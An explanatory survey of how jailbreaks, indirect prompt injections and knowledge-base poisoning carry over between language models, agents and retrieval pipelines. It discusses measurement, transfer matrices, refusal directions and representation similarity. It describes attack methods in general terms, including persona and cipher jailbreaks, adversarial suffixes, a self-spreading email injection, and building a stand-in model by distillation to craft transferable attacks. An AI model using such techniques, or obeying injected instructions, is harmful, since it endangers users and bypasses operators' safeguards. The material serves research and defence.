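# How attacks on AI systems carry over to other models, agents and retrieval pipelines, and how defenders keep track of them

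## What does it mean for an attack to carry over from one AI system to another?

An attack on an AI system is an input designed to make the system do something its developer, operator or user did not intend. Attackers usually design it for one particular system, and it carries over if the same input also works on another. This often happens, even between systems that share no parameters, developer or design, though an attack occasionally fails on a near copy of the original system. Researchers documented this in image classifiers in 2013 and found it again in chatbots a decade later. Attackers can therefore practise on a model that anyone may download, then attack a commercial service that they can only query. Defenders who read that an attack worked on another product cannot tell from that alone whether it will work on theirs.

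### Models, agents and retrieval pipelines

A language model is a program that continues text. It splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, written p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ). Software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. While computing these probabilities, the model converts the text into vectors of internal activations. The vector that encodes an input is called that input's representation.

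Developers train a model on a very large body of text and then train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Refusal can be measured in the model's internal activations. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) averages the activation vectors for a set of harmful requests and subtracts the average for a set of harmless ones. The result is a vector that earlier work had named the refusal direction. Adding it to the activations for a harmless request makes the model refuse, so the direction causes refusal and is not merely correlated with it.

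A model receives the user's message as part of a single sequence of tokens. The sequence usually begins with the operator's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, followed by the conversation and any documents the surrounding software has fetched. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to data and instructions sharing a channel, which lets anyone who controls some of the data insert instructions.

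An agent is a language model plus a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, permissions and a user interface. The harness sends the model a task and descriptions of the available tools. The model returns text that names a tool, such as a web search, and the details to pass to it. The harness runs the search, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final answer. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which compares the source code of eleven coding agents, defines the harness as everything except the model. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) divides it into eight components, including the sandbox and permissions, which are easy to confuse. The sandbox limits what the agent can execute at all, while permissions determine which of those actions it may take without asking. Either can fail while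 the other still works. A test of an agent tests the model and harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. The same model in two different harnesses is therefore two different targets.

A retrieval pipeline combines a retriever and a generator. The retriever searches a store of documents, called the knowledge base, for passages that match the user's question. The generator, a language model, writes an answer from the question and those passages. A company might use a retrieval pipeline to answer questions about its own financial reports, which weren't in the model's training data.

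### Three families of attack

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who tries to get the model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker only needs to be able to send messages.

In an indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in data that an agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a code file. The attacker does not need to interact with the agent directly, and the victim is often the agent's own user. According to NIST, such an injection can make the system useless to that user, make it give false answers or carry out the attacker's task, or make it leak private data.

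In knowledge-base poisoning, an attacker plants documents so that a retrieval pipeline fetches them and answers wrongly. NIST classifies this as indirect prompt injection, since here too the attacker works through data. It should still have its own name, because a planted document need not contain any instruction, and a false statement can be enough. For the attack to work, the retriever has to select the document from the whole store, and the generator then has to base its answer on it.

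### Payload and technique

A payload is the exact text, image or document that an attacker delivers. A technique is the general method that the payload is an example of. For instance, translating a harmful request into a language with little coverage in safety training is a technique, and one particular request in Zulu is a payload.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) express the distinction mathematically for jailbreaks. An attack instance is a transformation τ that turns a harmful request P into a new prompt P′ = τ(P), which the attacker sends. A method takes a system L₀, a set of practice requests and a judge (a person or program that decides whether an attempt succeeded), and produces a set of such transformations. The attacker develops the attack on L₀, the source model, and somebody then tries it on a system L, the target model. The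 attack is direct if L₀ and L are the same system, and a transfer attack if they differ.

### Transfer, adaptation and self-spreading

People say that attacks "propagate" when they mean any of three processes.

An attack transfers when the same payload, unchanged, succeeds on a system it was not made for. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) writes this condition as c(f_orig(p)) ∧ c(f_new(p)), meaning that the prompt p succeeds on both the original model and the new one, as judged by a fixed criterion c. Defenders can also use transfer to detect jailbreaks. Cai and colleagues first pass each incoming prompt to very small models and run a safety filter on their draft answers, reasoning that a jailbreak made for the large model will often work on the small ones too. This cut the rate of missed jailbreaks by 32.4% on average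 compared with filtering the prompt alone, though the standard deviation was about as large as the reduction.

In adaptation, a person or program reworks a known technique into a new payload for a new system. Attacks on diffusion language models show that adaptation can work where transfer mostly fails. An ordinary model writes one token after another, whereas a diffusion model starts from masked positions, fills in many of them in parallel and refines the result over several steps. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, reports that jailbreaks made for ordinary models transfer poorly to diffusion models. But *Harmful Responses Are Jailbreak Templates* (2026) found that attacks do work when researchers derive them from those same jailbreaks and convert them to suit the way diffusion models generate text. Testing only the old payloads would therefore have missed this vulnerability.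 If the attacker knows which defence the new payload must beat and designs it to do so, the attack is called an adaptive attack.

A self-spreading attack includes an instruction to pass itself on. NIST describes an email that directs an assistant built into a mail program to send similar emails to everyone in the user's contacts. Such an attack could spread only among copies of one product, without transferring between systems. If the recipients use other assistants, the attack has to work on those too in order to keep spreading.

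### What can differ between two systems

In machine learning, "architecture" usually means the layout of a neural network. In studies of how attacks carry over, "a different architecture" can mean several other things, and researchers do not always state which of them they changed.

In the nearest case, an attack carries over to a model from another family that also writes token by token but differs in size, training corpus or safety training. The target can also generate text in a different way, as diffusion models do. *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* (2026) attributes the weaker effect of existing jailbreaks on diffusion models to their refinement steps, which tend to suppress unsafe text during generation.

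Whether an attack transfers can also depend on the type of input it uses. Two studies had found that image jailbreaks seemingly did not transfer between models that accept both images and text. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) later developed text jailbreaks on two models of the same general kind at a time and tried them on fourteen others. The text jailbreaks often transferred, but the success rate for a single attack ranged from 0 to 100%, so a claim that an attack is "transferable" should name the targets.

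Two agents can run the same model in different harnesses. An injected instruction may lead the model to request a harmful action in both products, but one product's permission system may block it. Whether the attack "worked" there depends on whether the tester looks at the model's output or at what happened to the user's files. Retrieval pipelines can also use different retrievers, so a document that ranks first in one pipeline may never reach the generator in another.

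### Attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, as scored by a stated judge. For payloads p₁, …, pₙ, a target f and a judge c that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure,

ASR = (1/n) · Σ c(f(pᵢ)).

An attack's measured success can depend heavily on the judge, the method used to decide whether the attack worked. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight jailbreak techniques with 50 harmful requests on three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Translating the requests into rarely used languages succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) under a judge that only checks for the absence of stock refusal phrases. It succeeded in 4 of 150 (2.7%) under a language-model judge that scored whether each answer was a refusal, how specific it was and how convincing. The researchers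 read one target's final answers and found that in 31 of 50 cases the model had only translated the request back into English, which explained much of the gap because these answers contained neither a refusal phrase nor any help. A third judge, a trained classifier, was stricter than the language-model judge on some attacks and more lenient on others. A technique built on nested fictional scenes scored zero under the classifier and 37.3% under the language-model judge, while the translation attack scored far higher under the classifier.

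The number of tries matters as well. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

With p = 0.01, ninety attempts give about a 60% chance of at least one success, even though the attack has not improved. Nguyen and colleagues also sent one model the plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, a hundred times each. They counted a request as broken if the procedure found a success among the hundred answers, and got a rate of 100% with the phrase-matching judge and 50% with the language-model judge. Chouldechova and colleagues give the general rule that two success rates can be compared only if they estimate the same quantity, with the same goals, conditions and way of counting tries, and if the judge measures that quantity accurately.

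### How to read a transfer matrix

A transfer matrix lists attack success rates, with source models as rows and target models as columns. Suppose a tester develops 100 payloads on each of three hypothetical models, Ash, Birch and Cedar, then tries every payload once on every model and uses the same judge to score all the attempts. An extra row gives the success rate when the tester sends the harmful requests without an attack.

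| Developed on ↓, tried on → | Ash | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 90% | 60% | 20% |
| Birch | 30% | 80% | 10% |
| Cedar | 70% | 75% | 50% |
| Plain request, no attack | 2% | 30% | 0% |

The diagonal holds the direct attacks, and everything off it within the first three rows is transfer.

Each row shows how well the payloads from one source carry over to the other systems. Birch's payloads succeed 80% of the time on Birch itself, but only 30% and 10% on the other two. Cedar's succeed only 50% of the time on Cedar, but 70% and 75% on the other two.

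Each column shows how exposed one target is. Cedar's rates are low throughout. Birch's are high, partly because it complies with 30% of the harmful requests even without an attack. Payloads from Ash raise that rate by 30 points, to 60%. Without the baseline in the bottom row, a reader would attribute the full 60% to the payloads.

Transfer can be asymmetric. In two cells that mirror each other across the diagonal, payloads transfer from Cedar to Ash at 70% but from Ash to Cedar at 20%. Similarity between the two models cannot explain this gap on its own, because it is the same in both directions. The strength of the payloads or the resistance of the targets must also contribute. Ball and colleagues saw the same pattern in real models, where attacks developed on a Llama model transferred better to a less resistant Qwen model than attacks in the other direction did.

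The Cedar-to-Ash figure also depends on whether to count payloads that failed on the model they came from. Seventy payloads worked on Ash, but only fifty worked on Cedar, so at least twenty of the seventy had failed on Cedar. Cai and colleagues define transfer as success on both models, which excludes those twenty. The matrix counts them, and a defender of Ash should too, because they work on Ash whether or not they worked on Cedar. Some studies, however, try payloads on other models only if they first succeeded on the source model. Their percentages have a different denominator and do not belong in the same table.

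### Early history

Attacks carried over between models before chatbots existed, though the early figures are now mainly of historical interest. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a barely visible change to an image could make a classifier mislabel it, and that other networks often mislabelled the same altered image. Transfer could be stronger in one direction than the other. With handwritten digits, one network misread 26.2% of the images altered to fool a second, while the second misread 6.25% of those altered to fool the first. Random noise of similar strength caused errors of 2 to 3%. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, showed transfer between quite different learning methods, such as logistic regression and decision trees, and arranged the results in a matrix like the one above.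 Using a stand-in model built from 800 queries, they made commercial classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google mislabel 96.19% and 88.94% of altered inputs. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used a search program to find suffixes, strings of near-nonsense that made open language models comply with harmful requests when added to the end. Counting a request as broken if any of the suffixes worked, they reached 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4, 66.0% on PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude 2, none of which they had used in the search. Requests without a suffix had succeeded at most 8% of the time. The PaLM-2 figure is inflated relative to the others because that model got eight chances to answer each prompt. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tried such suffixes across thirteen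 open models and found the transfer inconsistent. All of these language models are several generations behind those in use at the end of 2026.

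## Why do attacks work on models they were not made for?

An attack carries over when two models share a weakness. They might share it because they learned the same patterns from similar data, encode inputs in similar ways, or were taught by their developers to refuse in similar ways. Experiments on small open models mostly support the encoding explanation. The more similarly two models encode inputs, the better the attacks that work on one predict which attacks work on the other. Many quite different jailbreaks also weaken the same internal signal that leads a model to refuse. But models that encode inputs similarly often have similar training too, and these experiments do not separate the two.

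### Explanations from image classifiers

Researchers first tried to explain transfer in image classifiers, and Ball and colleagues summarise two accounts from 2019. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to the data, from which they found that different models tend to learn similar non-robust features. These are patterns that help to predict the right label but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. For instance, a faint texture might be more common in photographs of cats than of dogs. If two classifiers both rely on that texture, an attacker who alters it to fool one will often fool the other.

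In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis and colleagues pointed to properties of the models, including their complexity and the similarity of their gradients. A model's gradient at an image is the direction of change that raises the model's error fastest. Suppose an attacker takes a small step of length ε along the source model's gradient. The target model's error then rises by about

ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ,

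where ‖g‖ is the length of the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. If they point the same way, cos θ is 1 and the step works as well as one designed for the target. If they are at right angles, cos θ is 0 and a small step does almost nothing.

The formula also shows how attacks can transfer better in one direction than the other. The angle between two models' gradients is the same in both directions, but one gradient may be much longer than the other. A model with a long gradient is easier to attack, whichever model the attack was made on.

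### Similar representations and transfer

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) extended the question to language models in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*. They tested 33 jailbreak strategies on 20 open-weight models. The first version of the paper, *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025), describes the method. Seven of the models were from the Llama family, seven from Gemma and six from Qwen, and they ranged from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers applied each strategy to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 payloads, and sampled ten responses to each payload from every model, over two million in all.

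A language-model judge scored each response from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully harmful and helpful). The strength of a payload p on a model is the average of its ten scores, and its success is the highest of them:

strength(p) = (1/10) · Σ scoreⱼ

success(p) = max scoreⱼ.

If two of ten responses score 0.9 and 0.7 and the other eight score 0, the strength (the mean score) is 0.16 and the success (the highest score) is 0.9. The researchers counted a payload as working on a target if its success there reached 0.5, so a payload with low strength can still count. Ten samples gave a much fuller picture than one would have, because the scores for nearly one prompt in five ranged from 0 to 1.

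Angell and colleagues measured how similar two models are by giving both the same 10,000 harmless prompts. They recorded each model's activations at the last token of each prompt, about four-fifths of the way through the model's layers. Within each model, they then linked each prompt to the 100 others with the closest activations. The similarity score is the number of links that appear in both models divided by the number that appear in at least one.

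A small example uses four prompts and one nearest neighbour each, in the hypothetical models Ash and Birch.

| Prompt | Nearest neighbour in Ash | Nearest neighbour in Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | Cake recipe | Cake recipe |
| Cake recipe | Bread recipe | Bread recipe |
| Sort a list in Python | Fix a Python bug | Fix a Python bug |
| Fix a Python bug | Sort a list in Python | Cake recipe |

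Ash and Birch share the three links in the first three rows. The last row adds one link from each model, so there are five different links in total. The similarity score is 3/5, or 0.6.

The score is lower than the fraction of neighbours the two models share, because each mismatch adds two links to the total. If that fraction is a, the score is a/(2 − a). A score of 0.28 therefore means the models share about 44 of each prompt's 100 neighbours. By chance they would share about one, for a score of 0.005. Because the score uses only the neighbour lists, it can compare models whose activation vectors have different lengths. The researchers used harmless prompts so that the score would not simply reflect how each model handles harmful ones.

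They then tested how well a payload's strength on the source model predicts whether it works on the target. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen payload that worked on the target had been stronger on the source than a randomly chosen payload that failed there. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect prediction. They averaged the results for the two directions.

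No pair of highly similar models had a low value, but some dissimilar pairs had high ones. In this sample, similarity therefore looks sufficient but not necessary for this kind of transfer. In a February talk, Angell (2026) called the overall correlation loose. It was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 models are that large, which leaves 15 distinct pairs. Three of the six are 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama.

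The finding is that similar models tend to be vulnerable to the same payloads, in roughly the same order. A high AUROC does not mean that many attacks transfer. If only ten of the 10,329 payloads worked on the target, and they were the ten strongest on the source, the AUROC would be 1. Averaging the two directions of transfer hides any difference between them.

### Making two models more alike

To test whether similar representations cause transfer or only correlate with it, Angell and colleagues tried to make pairs of models more similar through distillation, which trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. The attacks would later target the teacher. Qwen 2.5 7B learned from Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B from Qwen 2.5 7B, and Qwen 2.5 14B from Gemma 2 27B.

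The training data contained the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. It also contained 5,120 examples of the student itself refusing harmful requests, because further training can otherwise make a model less likely to refuse them. The researchers never sent the teacher a harmful request while preparing this data.

Similarity rose in all three pairs. For Gemma and Qwen it rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means that shared neighbours increased from about 44 in each hundred to about 59. The other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. Distillation within a family, from one Llama model to another, barely changed the score, perhaps because those models were already so similar.

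The researchers next selected the payloads that were strong on the student and averaged their success on the teacher. This average rose during distillation in all three pairs, whatever threshold they used for "strong". Since the payloads and the teacher had not changed, the rise means that success on the student had become a better predictor of success on the teacher.

Angell reported that a persona attack, which tells the model to play an amoral chatbot, had an average strength of almost 0.9 on Qwen 2.5 7B at first, while Llama 3.1 8B largely resisted it. After Qwen was trained on Llama's harmless answers, it began to refuse the attack too. Attacks like this one then drop out of the set that is strong on the student, Qwen, which raises the set's average success on the teacher, Llama.

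In a second test, the researchers ran a search program against each student before and after distillation to find new adversarial suffixes, the near-nonsense strings described earlier. In all three pairs, suffixes found on the distilled student worked better on the teacher than those found before distillation. According to Angell, the improvement was marginal for the smallest pair but around 50% or more for the larger ones. This is stronger evidence of a causal effect, because here distillation changed the attacks themselves.

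The distillation experiment still does not show that similar representations caused the transfer. Distillation also changed the students' answers and, in at least one case, which requests they refused. Similarity rose quickly and then levelled off, while transfer changed in a somewhat different way. Angell and colleagues suggest this is because they measured similarity at only one layer, whereas transfer depends on the whole model. They also tested only three pairs of models, one training setup and one kind of new attack.

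Whatever the mechanism, this result matters to defenders because an attacker can train a stand-in for a commercial model on that model's answers to ordinary requests, without sending harmful ones that might lead the provider to close the account. Angell and colleagues therefore recommend safeguards outside the model, such as separate classifiers that check its inputs and outputs.

### Why personas carry over and ciphers mostly do not

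Angell and colleagues found that persona attacks transfer far more often than cipher attacks. A persona attack rewrites the request in ordinary language, for example as part of a story or as a question from an expert. A cipher attack disguises the text, such as by encoding it or removing its vowels. The researchers argue that persona attacks use the representations of natural language that models share, while cipher attacks depend on the quirks of a particular model.

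A simpler explanation for some of the failures is that the target cannot read the cipher. In an example from Angell, a model received a request for malicious software with the vowels removed. It did not refuse, but misunderstood the request and described an ordinary way to connect to another computer. The judge gives low scores to both misunderstandings and refusals, so a low success rate does not show which occurred.

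Handa, Zhang and colleagues found in *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability* that models with better reasoning are more vulnerable to attacks written in unfamiliar ciphers because they can decode them. If transfer depends on ability, a cipher that fails on one model may work on a more capable one, even if the two models' representations are not especially similar. Sorting failed attacks by whether the model refused or misunderstood the request would help to show whether ability or similar representations explain the transfer.

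Persona attacks do not transfer to every model either. Angell estimates that the amoral-chatbot attack worked very well on only three to six of the 20 models. Persona attacks were also the most successful overall, so some of their advantage in transfer may come from their strength rather than their use of natural language.

### What a successful suffix does inside a model

The similarity score does not show how an attack defeats a model's refusals. For adversarial suffixes, Ball and colleagues looked for the answer in the refusal direction, introduced earlier. If a is the activation vector at a prompt's last token, at one chosen layer, then the direction for n harmful and m harmless prompts is

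v = (1/n) · Σ a(harmfulᵢ) − (1/m) · Σ a(harmlessⱼ).

Let a be the vector for a harmful request on its own, and a′ the vector for the same request with a suffix added. The researchers tested whether three quantities predict that the suffix will work:

- Refusal connectivity, a · v, measures how strongly the request alone activates the refusal direction.
- Suffix push, a · v − a′ · v, measures how far the suffix moves the activations away from refusal.
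- Orthogonal shift is the length of the part of the change from a to a′ that is at right angles to v.

Suppose activations had only two dimensions and v was (1, 0). If the suffix moved a request's vector from (5, 1) to (2, 5), the refusal connectivity would be 5, the suffix push 3 and the orthogonal shift 4.

For each of four models, Ball and colleagues developed 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests. They then tried each suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 results per model. Most of the study therefore tests whether suffixes carry over to other requests on the same model, not to other models.

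The researchers fitted a statistical model that predicts success from all three quantities together. The table gives the change in the log odds of success when one quantity rises by one standard deviation and the others are at their averages. The last row comes from a separate analysis of semantic similarity, the similarity in meaning between the request they developed a suffix for and the request they tried it on.

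| | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Variance explained by these quantities | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% |
| Variance explained by semantic similarity | 4.8% | 0.0% | 3.5% | 0.8% |

Suffix push had the largest effect on every model except Vicuna. Increasing it by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 21 (e³·⁰⁵) on Qwen and by about 3 on Llama 3.2. Attacks were generally less likely to succeed on requests that activated the refusal direction more strongly. The orthogonal shift mattered less, and its effect was positive on some models and negative on others.

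Semantic similarity between requests explained little of whether a suffix developed for one would work on another, so a shared topic, such as weapons, was a poor guide. The variance figures in the table use each model's own activations to measure similarity. Similarity measured by a separate model for comparing sentences explained even less.

The researchers also tested transfer between Llama 3.2 and Qwen. When they developed suffixes on Llama 3.2 and tried them on Qwen, the same three quantities predicted success, and suffix push again had a clear positive effect (1.34). None of the three had a significant effect in the other direction, probably because so few of Qwen's suffixes worked on Llama 3.2.

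One plausible reason for the asymmetry mentioned earlier is that a suffix has to be stronger to overcome Llama 3.2's refusals, so it is more than strong enough to work on Qwen.

Two experiments tested whether refusal activation and suffix push cause attacks to succeed. In the first, Ball and colleagues rephrased the requests to change how strongly they activated the refusal direction. Stronger activation went with lower success, as expected, but the correlations were weak (−0.08 for Qwen and −0.18 for Llama 3.2). In the second, they changed the search program to favour suffixes with a larger push. Success on Llama 3.2 rose from 1.38% to 2.14% at the best of six settings, but fell below 1.38% at the two strongest. Push therefore seems to have some causal effect, but favouring it in the search brought only a small gain.

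These results describe what a suffix has to do inside a model, but they don't explain why the same string of near-nonsense has that effect in two models trained separately. Similar representations or similar safety training could explain it.

### Different jailbreaks have similar effects

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) examined whether different kinds of jailbreaks, not just suffixes, have something in common inside a model. They collected 352 harmful requests and 26 types of jailbreaks, including personas, poems, adversarial suffixes and requests split into pieces. They used four models that are easy to jailbreak and three Llama models that are more resistant.

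For each type of jailbreak that worked, the researchers compared a model's activations with and without the jailbreak and averaged the difference over many requests. This average, called a jailbreak vector, shows how that type typically shifts the activations. In the four easier models, the vectors for different types pointed in broadly similar directions, with average cosine similarities between 0.49 and 0.66. (A cosine similarity of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.) The jailbreak vectors were much less similar to a vector for happiness, an unrelated concept, and to one for translation into Italian, which did not work as a jailbreak.

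The researchers then used this similarity as a defence. They reran successful jailbreaks while subtracting a jailbreak vector from the model's activations. The vector usually came from a different type of jailbreak. On the four easier models, the average success rate fell from 100% to between 0 and 14%, depending on the model and the vector. On the three Llama models it fell to between 0 and 18%, though these tests used only 37 to 50 jailbreaks per model. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left 57 to 85% of the jailbreaks working, so most of the effect did not come from just disturbing the model.

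The defence also made the models less capable. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, accuracy fell by up to 2.8 percentage points for the Vicuna and MPT models, up to 5 for the Llama models and 16 for Qwen. Among the easier four models, Qwen was also the one on which the defence worked best. The researchers think a better choice of layer and strength could reduce the loss of accuracy.

The researchers then looked for the shared mechanism. Most successful jailbreaks lowered the activation of a harmfulness direction, which the researchers computed in much the same way as the refusal direction. Removing this direction from the jailbreak vectors made the defence much weaker on Vicuna 13B, where the share of jailbreaks that still worked rose from 2% to 48%. On MPT the share rose only from 5% to 7%, so the vectors there must mainly have worked in some other way.

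The size of the drop in harmfulness also did not predict how well a jailbreak worked. Requests hidden in a set of poetry tasks caused one of the largest drops but succeeded only 33% of the time on Vicuna 13B. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery conclude that suppressing harmfulness is an important mechanism but not the only one. A model might, for instance, recognise that a request is harmful and still follow the instructions.

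This study compares jailbreaks within one model at a time, so it does not measure transfer between models, but its results make transfer less surprising. If many different inputs can weaken the same signal in one model, a payload may also weaken a similar signal in another model that does not closely match the one it was made for.

### Shared representations or shared training?

All of these experiments used small or medium-sized open models that generate text one token at a time. Angell and colleagues tested three model families, with no model above 70 billion parameters, and Ball and colleagues tested none above 13 billion. The results may not hold for models that work differently. For example, Gupta and colleagues argue that image jailbreaks fail to transfer because each model converts images into its own internal form. The experiments also provide little evidence about the much more capable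 models in commercial use at the end of 2026.

In Angell and colleagues' sample, models from the same family had more similar representations than models from different families. Angell pointed out that models in the same family may also have learned from the same data or from one another, so similarity could be a proxy for whatever makes attacks transfer. Even different families may share a lot of training text.

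The researchers took their similarity score from work on the "platonic representation hypothesis", which offers another possible explanation for transfer. According to this hypothesis, models trained on different data for different purposes come to represent the world in similar ways because they all learn about the same world. If so, attacks could transfer between models that had no training data in common.

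An audience member at Angell's talk objected that a Llama model just before refusal training and the same model just after it would represent harmless prompts almost identically but respond very differently to harmful ones. Angell agreed that one could construct such a counterexample, but replied that harmless prompts are a weak test of similarity, which makes it more striking that the correlation appears at all.

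All 20 models in the sample had safety training, so no pair matched a model that refused harmful requests with one that had never learned to. The finding that attacks never transferred weakly between highly similar models might not hold if such pairs were included. Similar representations can give two models the same potential weaknesses, but safety training also affects which attacks work.

In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) studied 79 models from 24 providers and 100 configurations of a single base model. They found that results from models already tested can help predict how vulnerable others are. But they compared models by their behaviour, and two models can behave alike because of their representations, their data or their safety training, so the comparison doesn't show which of these explains a shared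 vulnerability.

To separate these explanations, researchers would need to vary each factor independently. They could start by repeating Angell and colleagues' analysis using only pairs of models from different families. If similarity still predicted transfer, family membership could not be the whole explanation, though overlapping data still might be.

A better test would be to train small models from scratch on two separate bodies of text, then give each model one of two kinds of safety training. Some pairs of models would share only the text, some only the safety training, and some neither. If transfer depended mainly on safety training, attacks should transfer more between models that shared only safety training than between models that shared only text. If similar representations were enough, attacks should also transfer between models that shared neither, as long as their representations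 were still similar.

The distillation experiment could also be changed to separate the effect of representations from that of answers. Researchers could train two students on the same teacher's answers, but penalise one whenever its internal representations came too close to the teacher's. If the two students learned to answer equally well and only the unpenalised one produced attacks that transferred better, that would be strong evidence that shared representations help attacks transfer. If both did, the cause would more likely be something else they had learned from the teacher's answers. Trying the same attacks on a third, unrelated model would show whether distillation had made them better at exploiting the teacher's particular weaknesses or stronger against models in general.

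## Which differences between models stop an attack?

No difference that researchers have tested stops every kind of attack. Training two models separately usually stops attacks that act directly on a model's internal activations, because the models can give the same answers while encoding information along different directions. This may also explain why image jailbreaks failed to transfer between models in 2024, although text jailbreaks often transferred. Newer image jailbreaks do transfer. Attack prompts developed on a diffusion model also work on models that write one token at a time.

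### Image jailbreaks that failed to transfer

A vision-language model accepts images as well as text. In many of these models, a vision encoder turns the image into vectors, a small network called the projector converts these into vectors that a language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. An attacker who has the model's parameters can adjust the pixels of an image step by step until the model complies with harmful requests. One image often works for many requests.

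*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine et al., 2024) tested jailbreak images on more than 40 open-weight models. Each image worked on the model it was made for, usually within 500 optimization steps, but had little or no effect on other models, even those that shared a vision encoder or language model with the original. An image developed on eight models at once worked on all eight, but on none outside the group.

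The researchers then tested whether attacks transfer between nearly identical models. A language-model judge scored how harmful and helpful the answers were, and the score reached about 87.5% on the attacked model.

| How the target differed from the attacked model | Score on the target |
|---|---|
| Extra training data | 40–60%, up from about 15% without the attack |
| Two more passes through the same training data | About 40%, against about 30% without the attack |
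| A first stage of training for the projector alone | No transfer |

The last row suggests that differences in the projector limit transfer. Both models started from the same weights, but because of the extra stage, the target's language model began its own training with a different projector. Attacks on eight near copies at once transferred strongly to a ninth, except when the ninth was the model with the extra stage.

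*Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar and colleagues, 2024) also reports no transfer in Chameleon, a family of models without a projector. Chameleon turns an image into tokens from a fixed list and processes them together with the text tokens. This conversion is abrupt, so a search program cannot trace the effect of small pixel changes through it. The researchers used a smooth approximation of the conversion to develop their jailbreak images on the smaller Chameleon model.

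The researchers tried two versions of this approximation. Images from the first worked on 70.0% of requests with the approximation in place, but on none when the same model converted them in its ordinary way. Images from the second worked on 71.3% with the approximation and 47.5% without it. Neither kind worked on the larger Chameleon model. On LLaVA-1.6, a model with a projector, the images worked on 8 of 80 requests, compared with 7 when there was no attack. The second version is the fairer test of transfer, because images from the first failed on their own source model under normal conditions.

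### The same answers from different representations

Gupta and colleagues attribute the contrast between text and images to where an attack acts. Some attacks change an input that both models receive, such as a piece of text, while others change the activations inside one model. To show why this matters, they consider two networks that give the same output for every input.

The first network computes

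f(x) = w · φ(x),

where φ(x) is the representation of the input x, a vector of H numbers. The vector w, called the readout, turns that representation into an output. The second network has a different representation and a different readout:

φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w̃ = Qᵀw.

Here Q is an invertible matrix, such as a rotation. The two changes cancel out, so the outputs are identical:

f̃(x) = (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x) = f(x).

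If an attacker changes the input from x to x + δ, the two networks' outputs still match, so the attack transfers perfectly.

Suppose the attacker instead adds a vector δ to the representation. The first network's output changes by w · δ, and the second's by

(Qᵀw) · δ = w · (Qδ).

These two changes are equal for every δ only if Qᵀw = w, meaning that Q leaves the readout as it was.

A small example uses the hypothetical models Ash and Birch, with Q a rotation by 90 degrees.

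| | Ash | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Readout | (1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Representation of the input | (3, 4) | (4, −3) |
| Output | 3 | 3 |
| Representation after adding (1, 0) | (4, 4) | (5, −3) |
| Output after the attack | 4 | 3 |

Ash and Birch agree on the original input, but the attack changes only Ash's output.

Gupta and colleagues also calculate how much of an attack's effect carries over. For a given length, the strongest attack on the first network points along its readout w. The transfer ratio is the effect on the second network divided by the effect on the first:

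R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and Qw. If Q is a random rotation, R averages zero and is negative half the time, in which case the attack pushes the second network the wrong way. The average size of R, ignoring its sign, is approximately

√(2 / (πH)).

Several models with 7 or 8 billion parameters have activation vectors of 4,096 numbers. With H = 4,096, the average size is about 0.0125, so the second network's output changes by about 1.25% as much as the first's.

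This average shrinks slowly as the vectors gain dimensions, halving when H quadruples. The chance of strong transfer falls much faster. The probability that |R| is at least t is at most 2e^(−(H−1)t²/2). With 4,096 dimensions, the chance that at least a tenth of the effect carries over is less than three in a billion.

The researchers acknowledge that real models do not compute identical functions and that their representations differ by more than a random rotation. The proof shows only that two models can behave identically without sharing a weakness to internal attacks.

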